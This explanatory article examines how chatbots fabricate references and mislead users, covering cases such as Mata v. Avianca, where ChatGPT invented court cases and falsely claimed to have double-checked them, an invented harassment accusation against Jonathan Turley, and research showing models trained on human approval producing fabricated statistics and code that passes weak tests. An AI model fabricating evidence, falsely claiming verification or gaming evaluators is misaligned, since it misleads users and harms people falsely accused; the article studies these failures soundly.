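# How chatbots persuade users of falsehoods with fabricated references and confident argument

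## What it means for a chatbot to invent its evidence

A chatbot is a program that answers written questions in ordinary prose. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, and their answers are sometimes false. Some false answers cite evidence, such as a journal article with authors and page numbers, a court case or a link. The article may not exist, or it may be about something else. If the user objects, the chatbot may defend the error with more details like these. Some users come to believe the falsehood or to doubt something they had right. The problem became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

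A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It learns from an enormous amount of writing which tokens tend to follow others. To produce an answer, it estimates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that the model does not always choose the most likely token, because some randomness gives the output the variety of human writing. This basic procedure does not include checking a library catalogue.

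Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact without being instructed to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student's guess on a hard exam and blame training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

References are easy to invent because they all have the same parts: authors, year, title, journal, identifier. A model can fill in each part plausibly even when no such work exists. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models without web access for references. When they also required publication years within a set range, the models kept to the range almost perfectly, but the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the researchers could match to a real work fell from 38% to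 12%.

### An invented reference, part by part

*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in the journal *Nature*, examines each part of one reference that an AI model generated. Nearly every part closely resembles something real. The identifier in the last row is a DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to an article.

| Part | What is real | What a reader may infer |
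|---|---|---|
| Authors: Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenage mental health, and the other two have published with Schleider | Specialists wrote this |
| Title: "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article exists, though the authors' real titles share some of these words | The article addresses exactly this question |
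| Journal: *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | The journal exists | Editors and reviewers approved it |
| 2022, volume 18, pages 351–378 | The volume fits the year and the pages fit the volume | Somebody had the issue open |
| DOI | It begins like the journal's other DOIs but leads to no publication | Anyone could check this |

The title and DOI of a fabricated reference belong to no real publication, but both resemble real ones, so a reader who looks up neither may not notice. The people named as authors are best placed to notice. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript, submitted to a journal he helps to edit, that cited a 2021 article under his name called "Education governance and datafication". He never wrote the article, but he works on those topics and has published in the journal named, so almost any other reader would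 have had no reason to doubt the citation. A quick search then found the same title with a different year, a different journal and a co-author with whom he has written.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, looked at 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The detection company GPTZero had found them after peer review had let them through. Ansari suggests that a hurried reviewer asks whether the title suits the field, whether the link opens and whether the names are familiar, and that many invented references pass at least one of these tests. (One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname", and the reviewers missed that too.)

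It is unclear how much of a typical invented reference is real. Ansari put 66 of the 100 in a class defined as having every element made up. But researchers who spoke to Naddaf and Quill said that AI-generated references commonly combine fragments of genuine publications, and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier finding that real authors' names often appear beside fictitious titles. Part of this difference comes from how the references were classified. Ansari classified them alone, and at least one in the fully invented class has a working identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper.

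The form also persuades because people generally use style as evidence about a source, as Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots*. An account of high energy physics, for example, gains some credibility if its author can write like a physicist. That inference is fair for a human author, because the style usually takes years of study to acquire. A language model reproduces the style whether or not the content is right.

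### Ways for a reference to fail, and how to catch them

A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, case, book or page that does not exist. Detecting one requires looking it up. The manual check that Naddaf and Quill describe starts with the link or DOI, then moves to a web search and finally to the journal's own archives. A search engine alone would be weaker proof because, as Information Matters explains, scholarly search systems also collect the citations inside other papers, so a non-existent article can appear in the results once several authors have cited it. A librarian named Waite told Retraction Watch that the journal issues that should have contained some requested articles held completely different ones. Of the 14 references in the paper that cited them, 12 turned out not to exist.

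Many cases are messier than that. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference with a real title and the correct conference, but with every author wrong and a page number on which no paper starts. Is that a fabricated reference or a badly damaged real one? Zhao and colleagues settle such questions with a score. For each reference they search two databases and compare the nearest records with it:

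s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the journal or conference, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 0.85 or more counts as existing, one that scores below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything between is unresolved. A reference with the right title, year and conference but none of the right authors would score 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, so it would be unresolved. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but could not decide on the other 15. Studies that set these thresholds differently can report different rates of fabrication for the same references.

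A misreported source is a real source that someone cites for something it does not say. Every lookup succeeds because the authors, title and DOI are correct. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank this as the hardest failure to detect, because somebody has to obtain the text, find the passage and judge whether it supports the claim or whether the writer has quoted selectively or overgeneralized a narrow finding. They advise examiners of student dissertations to look up every reference but read only a sample of the sources, starting with those cited for the central claims.

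A related problem arises with chatbots that use retrieval, which means they search documents or the web and answer from what they find, usually with links attached to particular sentences. A linked page may well be real and on the right subject but still not support the sentence beside the link. Checking this means comparing each sentence with its page. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research reports, automates the comparison with language models, which extract the claims and mark each one as supported, contradicted or insufficient (the page does not settle the matter). The study then calculates the share of claims with support, first among those with links and then among all claims. If a report makes 20 claims, links 10 of them, and the linked pages support 8, the shares are 80% and 40%. A report can score well on the first measure by linking very few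 of its claims.

A chatbot's statement can match its source exactly and still be false. Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, took a story about microscopic bees powering computers from a real April Fool's article and presented it as fact.

### What can happen to the user's belief

A chatbot may lead a user with no view on a question to accept a falsehood, make a user surer of a false belief they already hold, or cause a user who knows the right answer to doubt it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes it more likely that a false belief will grow stronger. Researchers call it overreliance when someone accepts a chatbot's wrong answer, whether or not they had a better answer beforehand.

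How far a user should rely on a confident answer depends on the speaker's calibration, which is how closely the confidence a speaker has or expresses matches how often the speaker is right. If a well-calibrated speaker claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred statements, about ninety of them are true. A made-up page number makes a chatbot sound certain of a claim but gives the user no evidence that the claim is true.

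Researchers measure belief change by asking people to rate a claim before and after they read an answer or talk to a chatbot, usually from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). In an invented example, one group talks to a chatbot that supports a false claim, and its average rating rises from 30 to 48. A control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, and its average rises from 30 to 33, perhaps because answering the same question twice shifts people a little. The effect of the chatbot's support for the false claim is then 18 − 3 = 15 points.

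Many studies report a standardised effect size so that results measured on different scales can be compared. It is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread. If the standard deviation is 30 points, a 15-point difference gives an effect of 15 / 30 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the misled group would then give a higher rating than roughly 69% of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result also depends on which standard deviation is used. Changes in each person's rating often vary less than the ratings themselves, and if the standard deviation of those changes were 20, the same 15 points would give an effect of 0.75.

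An average shift in belief of 15 points could mean that everyone moved by 15, or that a quarter of the group moved by 60 and nobody else moved, which would be far more worrying. The scale can also understate growing certainty. Someone who rates a falsehood at 95 can rise by only 5 points, even if the conversation has made the belief much harder to dislodge. A study can detect doubt about true claims only if it asks about them. Suppose a chatbot lowers belief in a false claim from 40 to 30 and belief in a true one from 80 to 70. A study that asked only about the false claim would record a benefit, although the users are no better at telling the two apart.

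### Falsehoods nobody asked for, and falsehoods to order

To measure how strongly a chatbot can mislead people, researchers often instruct a model to argue for something false. This design is sensible because every participant meets a falsehood and the researchers choose which one. But it differs from a case where a student asks for sources and gets two invented ones. Shao distinguishes the two by human agency, since a person initiates deliberate deception but nobody chooses the particular falsehood in a hallucination. Shao also notes that people tend to credit the persuasive power of hallucinations to their fluent and authoritative tone, but that this power still needs testing.

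A model instructed to argue for a falsehood pushes one claim for a whole conversation. An unprompted error may be a single wrong detail among twenty correct ones, on a point where the user had no opinion. The error could be less persuasive because the model doesn't keep arguing for it, or more persuasive because the correct details give the user good reason to trust the wrong one. An experiment with an instructed model also doesn't measure how often the falsehood would arise without instruction. If a false answer shifts belief by 15 points but only one conversation in fifty contains one, the average shift across all conversations is 0.3 points, though the people who received the false answer still shift by 15.

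Some findings should still carry over, because the reader sees only the text, and the same answer will affect the same reader in the same way whatever instruction lay behind it. So if adding a reference makes a false statement more believable in an experiment, the result applies to hallucinations to the extent that they resemble the experimental text and reach people in a similar frame of mind, which has to be shown case by case.

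Some experiments fall in between, because the researchers tell the model to persuade but say nothing about lying. The model may then make more checkable factual claims per conversation, a measure called claim density, and some of those claims may be false. Other experiments impose a truth constraint, an instruction or trained tendency to argue only with claims the model takes to be accurate.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

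Many writers dislike the word "hallucination". Pantsar and Fabry point out that a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, and that chatbots, as far as anyone knows, have no perceptual experiences. Some journalists and clinicians prefer "confabulation", which means filling gaps in memory without intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reject this too, because confabulation in that sense concerns a person's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have.

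In a 2024 article, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit" for such output. They took it from Harry Frankfurt, who defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which involves indifference to truth but no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims. They argue only tentatively that it produces "hard" bullshit, which does involve that intention. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply published online, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. Pantsar and Fabry agree that the word makes the program sound too human, and would rather call the output "factually incorrect" or "wrong".

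Part of this dispute is about metaphors, but Magnus and Fisher disagree more substantively about whether a chatbot can produce anything but bullshit. Magnus holds that it cannot, because the program models discourse but not the world. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, counts it as bullshit when a model answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On Fisher's account, the label depends on how a particular system works, so a chatbot that checks a reference against a catalogue before printing it deserves the label less than one that does not.

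## The first cases, 2022 to 2023: users who doubted and were reassured

The first public version of ChatGPT could not search the internet, and its training text ended in September 2021. Many early users did not know this and thought it was a kind of search engine. Others knew a lot about such programs and still found its references hard to dismiss.

### Kubacka and the phenomenon she made up

In December 2022 Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phenomenon she had invented using terms from real physics. She explained in NPR's *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you* that she wanted to test whether the program could distinguish things that exist from things that don't. The answer was so specific and plausible, and its citations looked so respectable, that she checked whether the phenomenon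 was real after all. She found that the cited publications, attributed to well-known physicists, did not exist.

She seems to have acted on her doubt only by looking up the references herself. NPR does not describe her challenging ChatGPT about them. She described the phenomenon to NPR as something "that I thought that I know doesn't exist", and nothing in the report suggests that she ever came to believe in it.

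This is one person's recollection, so it can't show how often such answers unsettle people. But Kubacka was about as well protected as a user can be, because she knew the field, was running a test, and had made up the phenomenon herself. A student who half remembered the term from a lecture would have had much less reason to doubt the answer. Kubacka also worried about the opposite error, that people who come across bogus references will stop trusting scientific citations at all.

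### Davis and the study that ChatGPT withdrew

A month later Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, asked ChatGPT about two scientific controversies (Davis, 2023, *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*). He first asked whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and it answered correctly and described the flaws in the original study. He then asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT replied that they can, and that a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*, had found that tweeted articles received 9% more citations on average.

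Davis had followed this research since graduate school and had published criticisms of some of it, but he had never heard of the study. He spent 20 minutes searching the literature and the association's press releases, then contacted an editor at *Science*, who didn't know of it either. He asked ChatGPT for the source only after that. It apologised, called the study a mistake and said it could not find any such research from the AAAS. When Davis asked how the mistake had happened, ChatGPT attributed it to training data that ended in 2021.

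ChatGPT was right to retract the study, but the reasons it gave were wrong. "I cannot find" implies a search, and this version of ChatGPT could not search. As Davis pointed out, being out of date does not explain how it produced a study that does not exist. The apology also did not withdraw the general claim that tweets can increase citations, so a user with no view of their own might have gone on believing it without the evidence.

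Davis thought that the apology turned bullshit into a lie, because it amounted to a confession. Kubacka replied in the comments under his article that a program without a notion of truth cannot lie. She wrote that the model had produced a reference to the AAAS because such references are common in that type of text.

Two other comments described users questioning a source. Ruth Smalley's husband, an academic, asked ChatGPT for the page number of a quotation he could not find in the book, and it admitted to making up quotations. Natan Slifkin looked up several papers that ChatGPT had cited and found that they did not exist. When he asked whether it had made them up, it answered that it never makes up scientific papers, whereas the other two users got an admission.

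### Mata v. Avianca

The best-documented early case began in February 2022, when Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The airline argued that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Avianca had gone through bankruptcy in the meantime, so Mata's lawyers looked for court decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit.

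Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (P. Kevin Castel, 2023), the federal judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, quotes what Schwartz typed.

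Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT began with generalities, noted that the answer depended on the country, and then stated that the limit does pause, citing no cases. Schwartz asked for case law in support, then for specific holdings in federal cases, then for more cases. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". In the prompts that appear in the ruling, Schwartz never asked whether the argument was right or requested cases against it.

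In a statement reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Schwartz later said he had searched as he would in any legal database, starting with a broad question and moving to narrower ones. The broad answer matched what he already understood of the law. After that, the chatbot answered yes to every request and gave citations that appeared genuine.

The most useful of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court that settled the disputed point in Mata's favour. Schwartz had only an excerpt, which he quoted in the brief. He could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him. They filed the brief on March 1, 2023.

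Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz later testified that when he read their reply he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere. Maybe it's unpublished." He also thought it might be difficult to access. In April Judge Castel ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce copies, and Schwartz understood that the judge had searched too and found nothing.

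He responded with more output from ChatGPT. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noticed that five of the attachments were screenshots that still showed a button from ChatGPT's interface. The lawyers reported that they could not find one case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the invented *Varghese* opinion cited as a precedent.

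*Varghese* superficially resembles a judicial opinion. Its docket number belongs to another case, and one of the three real appeals judges it names sits on a different court. It starts with a widow's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to Anish Varghese, whom the airline kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the opinion stops before reaching a conclusion. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another invented case, cites itself as authority. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and said that reading the opening passages would have exposed it as fake.

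On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Three weeks later Schwartz (2023), in *Affidavit*, admitted for the first time that the cases came from ChatGPT. He swore that the program had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached screenshots from his phone as evidence. He had typed "Is Varghese a real case". In one reply, ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion and said that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. He had also asked whether the other cases were fake. Slashdot's *Lawyer 'Greatly Regrets' Relying on ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces ChatGPT's answer that they were real and could be found in reputable databases.

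Schwartz may not have asked ChatGPT whether a case was real until after he had filed it, although in the popular version of the story he had doubts, asked, and filed because it said yes. He gave no date for the questions. His affidavit in May strongly suggested that he had asked before one of the two filings, in which case the false assurance helped to mislead a court. In June he declared instead that he had asked only after the order of May 4, when he already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was fake, and that the assurance confirmed his suspicion. If so, it came too late to affect either filing.

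Castel believed neither version and counted the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also admitted that he looked up *Varghese*, failed to find it and submitted it anyway, though his testimony leaves open whether he searched before the brief in March or before the copies in April. Schwartz maintained that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. Castel rejected this and concluded that Schwartz had known enough to see that the cases were probably fake and had avoided finding out. In June 2023 he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and required them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He noted that the record would look quite different if they had told the truth about the cases in March or April.

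So Mata v. Avianca is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that a chatbot's reassurance persuades people. It is better evidence that the first answer persuades them. Schwartz said the cases had seemed authentic because they had captions, judges' names and detailed facts. He also thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, so when he could not find a case, he could assume it existed somewhere he had not looked. His testimony was self-serving, but others with nothing at stake reasoned the same way. One reader of Davis's article was sure that ChatGPT had found a text somewhere that cited the AAAS study.

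### Why asking the chatbot again is not a check

ChatGPT had no connection to Westlaw or LexisNexis, so its answers to Schwartz's questions gave him no information about the cases. Willison objected that double-checking is "not something it can do", and suggested that ChatGPT said it had double-checked because people so often say they have when asked "are you sure?"

A check tells you something only if its result depends on the fact in question. In terms of probability, a "yes" changes the odds that a case is real like this:

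odds after the answer = odds before × (chance of "yes" if the case is real ÷ chance of "yes" if it is invented)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer thinks a case is equally likely to be real or fake, and asks a chatbot that answers "yes" for 95 of every 100 real cases and 90 of every 100 invented ones. A "yes" raises the probability that the case is real from 50% to about 51%. If the lawyer instead searches a database that holds 95 of every 100 real cases and no invented ones, and finds nothing, the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. Asking the chatbot afterwards and getting a "yes" leaves it at about 5%. A lawyer who feels reassured by that answer is giving it more weight than the database search, which is much stronger evidence.

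Nobody measured these rates for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the anecdotes suggest that users had little reason to rely on its answers. In May 2023 Willison repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise *Varghese*. Sometimes it produced a realistic summary, and sometimes it apologised that it could find no information about the case. An apology was therefore no more reliable a check than an assurance, even when it happened to be right, as Davis's was. A user who challenged a genuine reference might also get an apology and discard it.

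Asking for more evidence has the same weakness if the same model supplies it. In a passage reprinted in Mind Matters News' *Chatbot offers info on a legal case*, John West recalls a 2023 exchange in which Google's Bard chatbot attributed the ruling against teaching intelligent design in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* to the US Supreme Court. A federal district court decided that case. When West asked Bard to support its claims, it repeatedly invented further rulings. (West and his publisher both have a stake in intelligent design, but anyone can confirm which court decided *Kitzmiller*.) Tax Research UK's *Chat GPT a word of warning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave a British blogger made-up references to his own blog, then took responsibility and promised to verify every reference from then on. Such a promise is also just more text. A chatbot that does consult a database can provide an independent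 check, but the check comes from the database, and the user needs to see the record it found.

### Bing and the wrong year

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot argued with a user about what year it was. The user had asked where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened two months earlier. Bing replied that the film was not out yet and insisted that the year was 2022. When the user objected that his phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that something was wrong with the phone. It then accused him of being rude and demanded an apology. He posted screenshots, which spread as a joke.

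Bing was at least as confident as ChatGPT had been about *Varghese*, and far more aggressive, but there is no sign that it persuaded anyone. It gave no evidence, and the user could check the answer on any calendar. A single anecdote can't show which of these mattered more, but fabricated evidence, such as a news report about a fault in the world's clocks, would probably have failed too. The comparison does suggest that confidence alone achieves little when the user already has a reliable answer. Schwartz, by contrast, was working on a federal question he didn't know well and had poor access to the cases.

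### An accusation with a newspaper behind it

In spring 2023 an invented source harmed somebody outside the conversation. A law professor at UCLA who was researching ChatGPT asked it for five examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, with quotations from newspaper articles. It named five people, including his friend Jonathan Turley. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student* reports that Turley told Fox News three of the five stories were clearly false.

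The entry on Turley falsely placed him at Georgetown University Law Center and included an invented accusation by a former student that he had made inappropriate comments on a class trip to Alaska. It cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article as its source. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reproduces part of the entry, including a quotation from the supposed complaint. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that Turley teaches at George Washington University, that he has never taken students on a trip to Alaska or anywhere else, that no student has accused him of harassment, and that the *Post* article did not exist. The *Post* later published an article about the fabrication, and 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* quotes its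 headline.

Nobody in this episode seems to have believed the accusation. Turley knew that it was false, and his friend was testing the program and warned him. The danger was that other readers would believe it. An employer or a student who got the same answer would have seen a quotation about a real person, attributed to a real newspaper. If they searched for the article and found nothing, they could have assumed, as Schwartz did, that it was hard to access, or that the newspaper had taken it down. The request also made a harmless answer unlikely because it asked for five cases with press quotations, whether or not the model could supply them.

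People also passed on invented sources without doubting them. In *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, the journalist Maggie Hicks (2023) describes a researcher who asked a library at the University of Southern California for 35 articles about "loan-out corporations", a tax arrangement. Amy Chatfield, a librarian there who can usually obtain almost anything, could not find any of them. Then she noticed that every title contained the same phrase, and that many of the articles dated from 2018 or 2019, suspiciously soon after the 2018 tax law that had made the term popular. The list had come from ChatGPT. It had fooled the researcher and one of Chatfield's colleagues, and Chatfield herself "for a good 10 minutes". She discovered the problem because she had to fetch the articles, whereas someone who only wanted to cite them could have gone on believing they existed.

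### A passing defect with a warning label

Many people expected the problem to go away. One commenter on Davis's article presumed that "further refinement" would resolve it. Another suggested requiring ChatGPT to give references for any research it mentioned, which would have encouraged it to invent more. At the end of January 2023 OpenAI announced an upgrade with "improved factuality". NPR (2023) briefly tested it on rocket science and found that it may have improved but still made errors in important equations. Hicks noted that by August OpenAI was advertising GPT-4, then available to subscribers for $20 a month, as more accurate. But the AI researcher Gary Marcus told NPR that it was a "fantasy" to think more data would solve the problem of truth.

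Meanwhile, OpenAI relied on warnings. ChatGPT's first users saw a notice that it "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cautioned that month against relying on it for anything important. By May 2023 every page had a warning at the bottom about inaccurate information on "people, places, or facts". Schwartz swore that he had not known the content could be false. It is unclear whether he ever noticed a warning, and he could not have learned from the word "occasionally" that a case with a court, a date and a page number might be entirely made up.

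Willison doubted that labels would work, since users ignore small print. He hoped instead that the story of Mata v. Avianca would spread widely enough to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. The story did spread, but Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that hope naive, because a database of court decisions about invented material already listed 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

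## Why models invent references and then defend them

When Steven Schwartz consulted ChatGPT, it first stated that a bankruptcy pauses the time limit for a lawsuit, and it invented cases only when he asked for support. In May 2023, the month Schwartz told the court where the cases had come from, a group of computer scientists published an experiment on what a model does after it has given a wrong answer.

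### Committing to an answer too early

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that gives a false explanation lacks the knowledge to get it right. They gave ChatGPT and its more capable successor, GPT-4, three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. Those in the third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether someone could use them to get from one given city to another. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

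To justify a wrong answer to questions like these, a model has to give a specific falsehood, such as a factor of a prime number. Both models answered "yes" or "no" before explaining more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 83%. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but that product is 9,685. The researchers then asked about each false claim alone in a new session. Asked whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 answered no. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

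Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, and they explain that it happens because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it then continues. Checking whether a number is prime takes several steps, but the model has to produce its first word in one step, so that word is often little better than a guess. After "No", the most natural continuation is a factorisation, and a retraction would be odd.

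The prime number questions are the weakest part of this evidence. "No" was the wrong answer to every first question in that set and the right answer to every follow-up, so a model that habitually answered "no" could make the error and then appear to recognize it. The flight questions don't have this problem. GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" to 442 of those 500 questions, and in 417 of those cases it then rejected a step of the route it had just proposed.

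Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Some errors remained because a mistake in an early step could lead to more mistakes later. ChatGPT once wrote that three flights left a city when only two did, and then invented a third to match.

Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This has made early commitment much less of a problem for questions that a model can work out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells out the word and reliably finds one. But a model can't work out whether a journal published the article in a reference, so it has to have stored that fact or look it up.

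Snowballing may still help to explain why a chatbot defends a reference. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes it as an association that gets stronger, so that a false premise or several wrong answers in a row make another false answer more likely. If a user questions a court case in the same conversation that produced it, the text that the model continues includes the invented case and everything ChatGPT wrote about it. A new conversation would remove that influence, but it would not give the model a record of the case. Snowballing can't explain why ChatGPT sometimes did the opposite, as when it apologised to Phil Davis and withdrew the study.

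### Training on human approval

Developers turn a model that has only learned to continue text into a chatbot by training it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, so this training can favour flattery, and it might also favour wrong answers that are hard to spot.

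Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers hired online, had three minutes with the passage, less time than most people would need to read it. The other model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write tests and run the code. The researchers paid more for correct judgements, and compared the answers each model gave before and after RLHF without telling the evaluators which was which.

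| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

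The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent at least as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so they were not being lazy.

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its inventions more convincing. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with what the researchers describe as fabricated statistics, presented as quotations. One quotation credited "Robert Kiley and colleagues" with a 2008 estimate of the benefit to Australia's economy, in dollars and as a percentage. The evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." After RLHF, the programming model wrote convoluted code that still passed the few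 simple tests the students had time to write.

These figures call for great caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. In the comments under *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, a reader reports that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but the reader is not persuaded. In a forum version of their critique, the critics still accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they add that this has happened in practice.

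The bugs make it unclear whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers, so the rise of 18 to 24 points is a poor guide to commercial chatbots. They matter less to the study's other finding, because many human readers did accept false answers that came with orderly arguments and invented figures, however the model had come to write them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods can also reduce falsehoods, by making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise those as false much more easily than a made-up page number.

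### Facts that appear only once

Models invent things before any rater has seen their answers, though training on raters' approval might explain why the inventions are convincing. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models would invent things even if their training text contained no errors.

Birthdays illustrate the problem because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. A model learns a famous person's birthday because it appears many times in the training text. Other birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and most never appear. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next example will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that imitates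 the text will give birthdays as often as the text does, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all of its dates for those people will be wrong.

The theorem behind this sets a minimum error rate for a model fresh from its first stage of training:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The second term is small when there are many possible wrong answers, and the third shrinks as N grows. With s = 0.20 and N = 100 million, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. The bound holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified setting where each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random.

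The last term, δ, is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning that it reproduces the frequencies of its training text. This kind of calibration, usually considered a virtue, forces the model to guess. It can avoid the errors only by departing from those frequencies and answering "I don't know" more often than such answers occur in the text. For this reason Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use.

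A more general version of the argument compares writing with judging. The model is given a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and it accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus small corrections. The factor of two makes sense in the extreme case where nothing distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, because the model will then misjudge about half of them, but will be wrong almost every time it has to write one date out of 365. By contrast, models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn.

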